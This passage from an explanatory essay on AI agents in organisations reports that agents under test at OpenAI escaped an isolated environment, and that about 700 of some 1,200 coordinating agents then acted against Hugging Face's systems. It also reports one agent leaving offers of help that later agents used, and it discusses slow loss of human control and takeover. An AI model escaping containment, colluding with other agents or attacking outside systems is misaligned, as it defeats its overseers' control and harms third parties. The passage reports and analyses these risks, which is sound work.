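Hall expected organisations of AIs to be varied, which could make them safer because members that differ can catch one another's misconduct. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 usually began the attack, while the three other models seldom or never did. Having one of them check Mythos 5's actions might have stopped the attack. But Järviniemi and colleagues found similar failures in several companies' models, so a mixture of models offers only partial protection.

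Agents can also misbehave more effectively when they organise. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an environment it had designed to isolate them from the internet, and affected systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in a shared channel, and that about 700 joined in the actions against Hugging Face. They divided up the tasks and shared what they learned. In AISI's test, one agent also left public offers of help that later agents found and used.

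Nobody planned these groups, and the division of labour that makes an organisation a better learner also helped the agents do things they shouldn't have. Christiano considers the Hugging Face case close in form to an attempted takeover. He thinks it mainly lacked a tendency to treat people as obstacles and the ambition to take full control.

Hall's organisations would offer even less protection against a slow loss of control, because he expected them to eventually replace human institutions. Rivalry among them might prevent any one from ruling the rest, but people would stay in control only if they could still overrule or replace the organisations, and competition would tend to make that harder every year.
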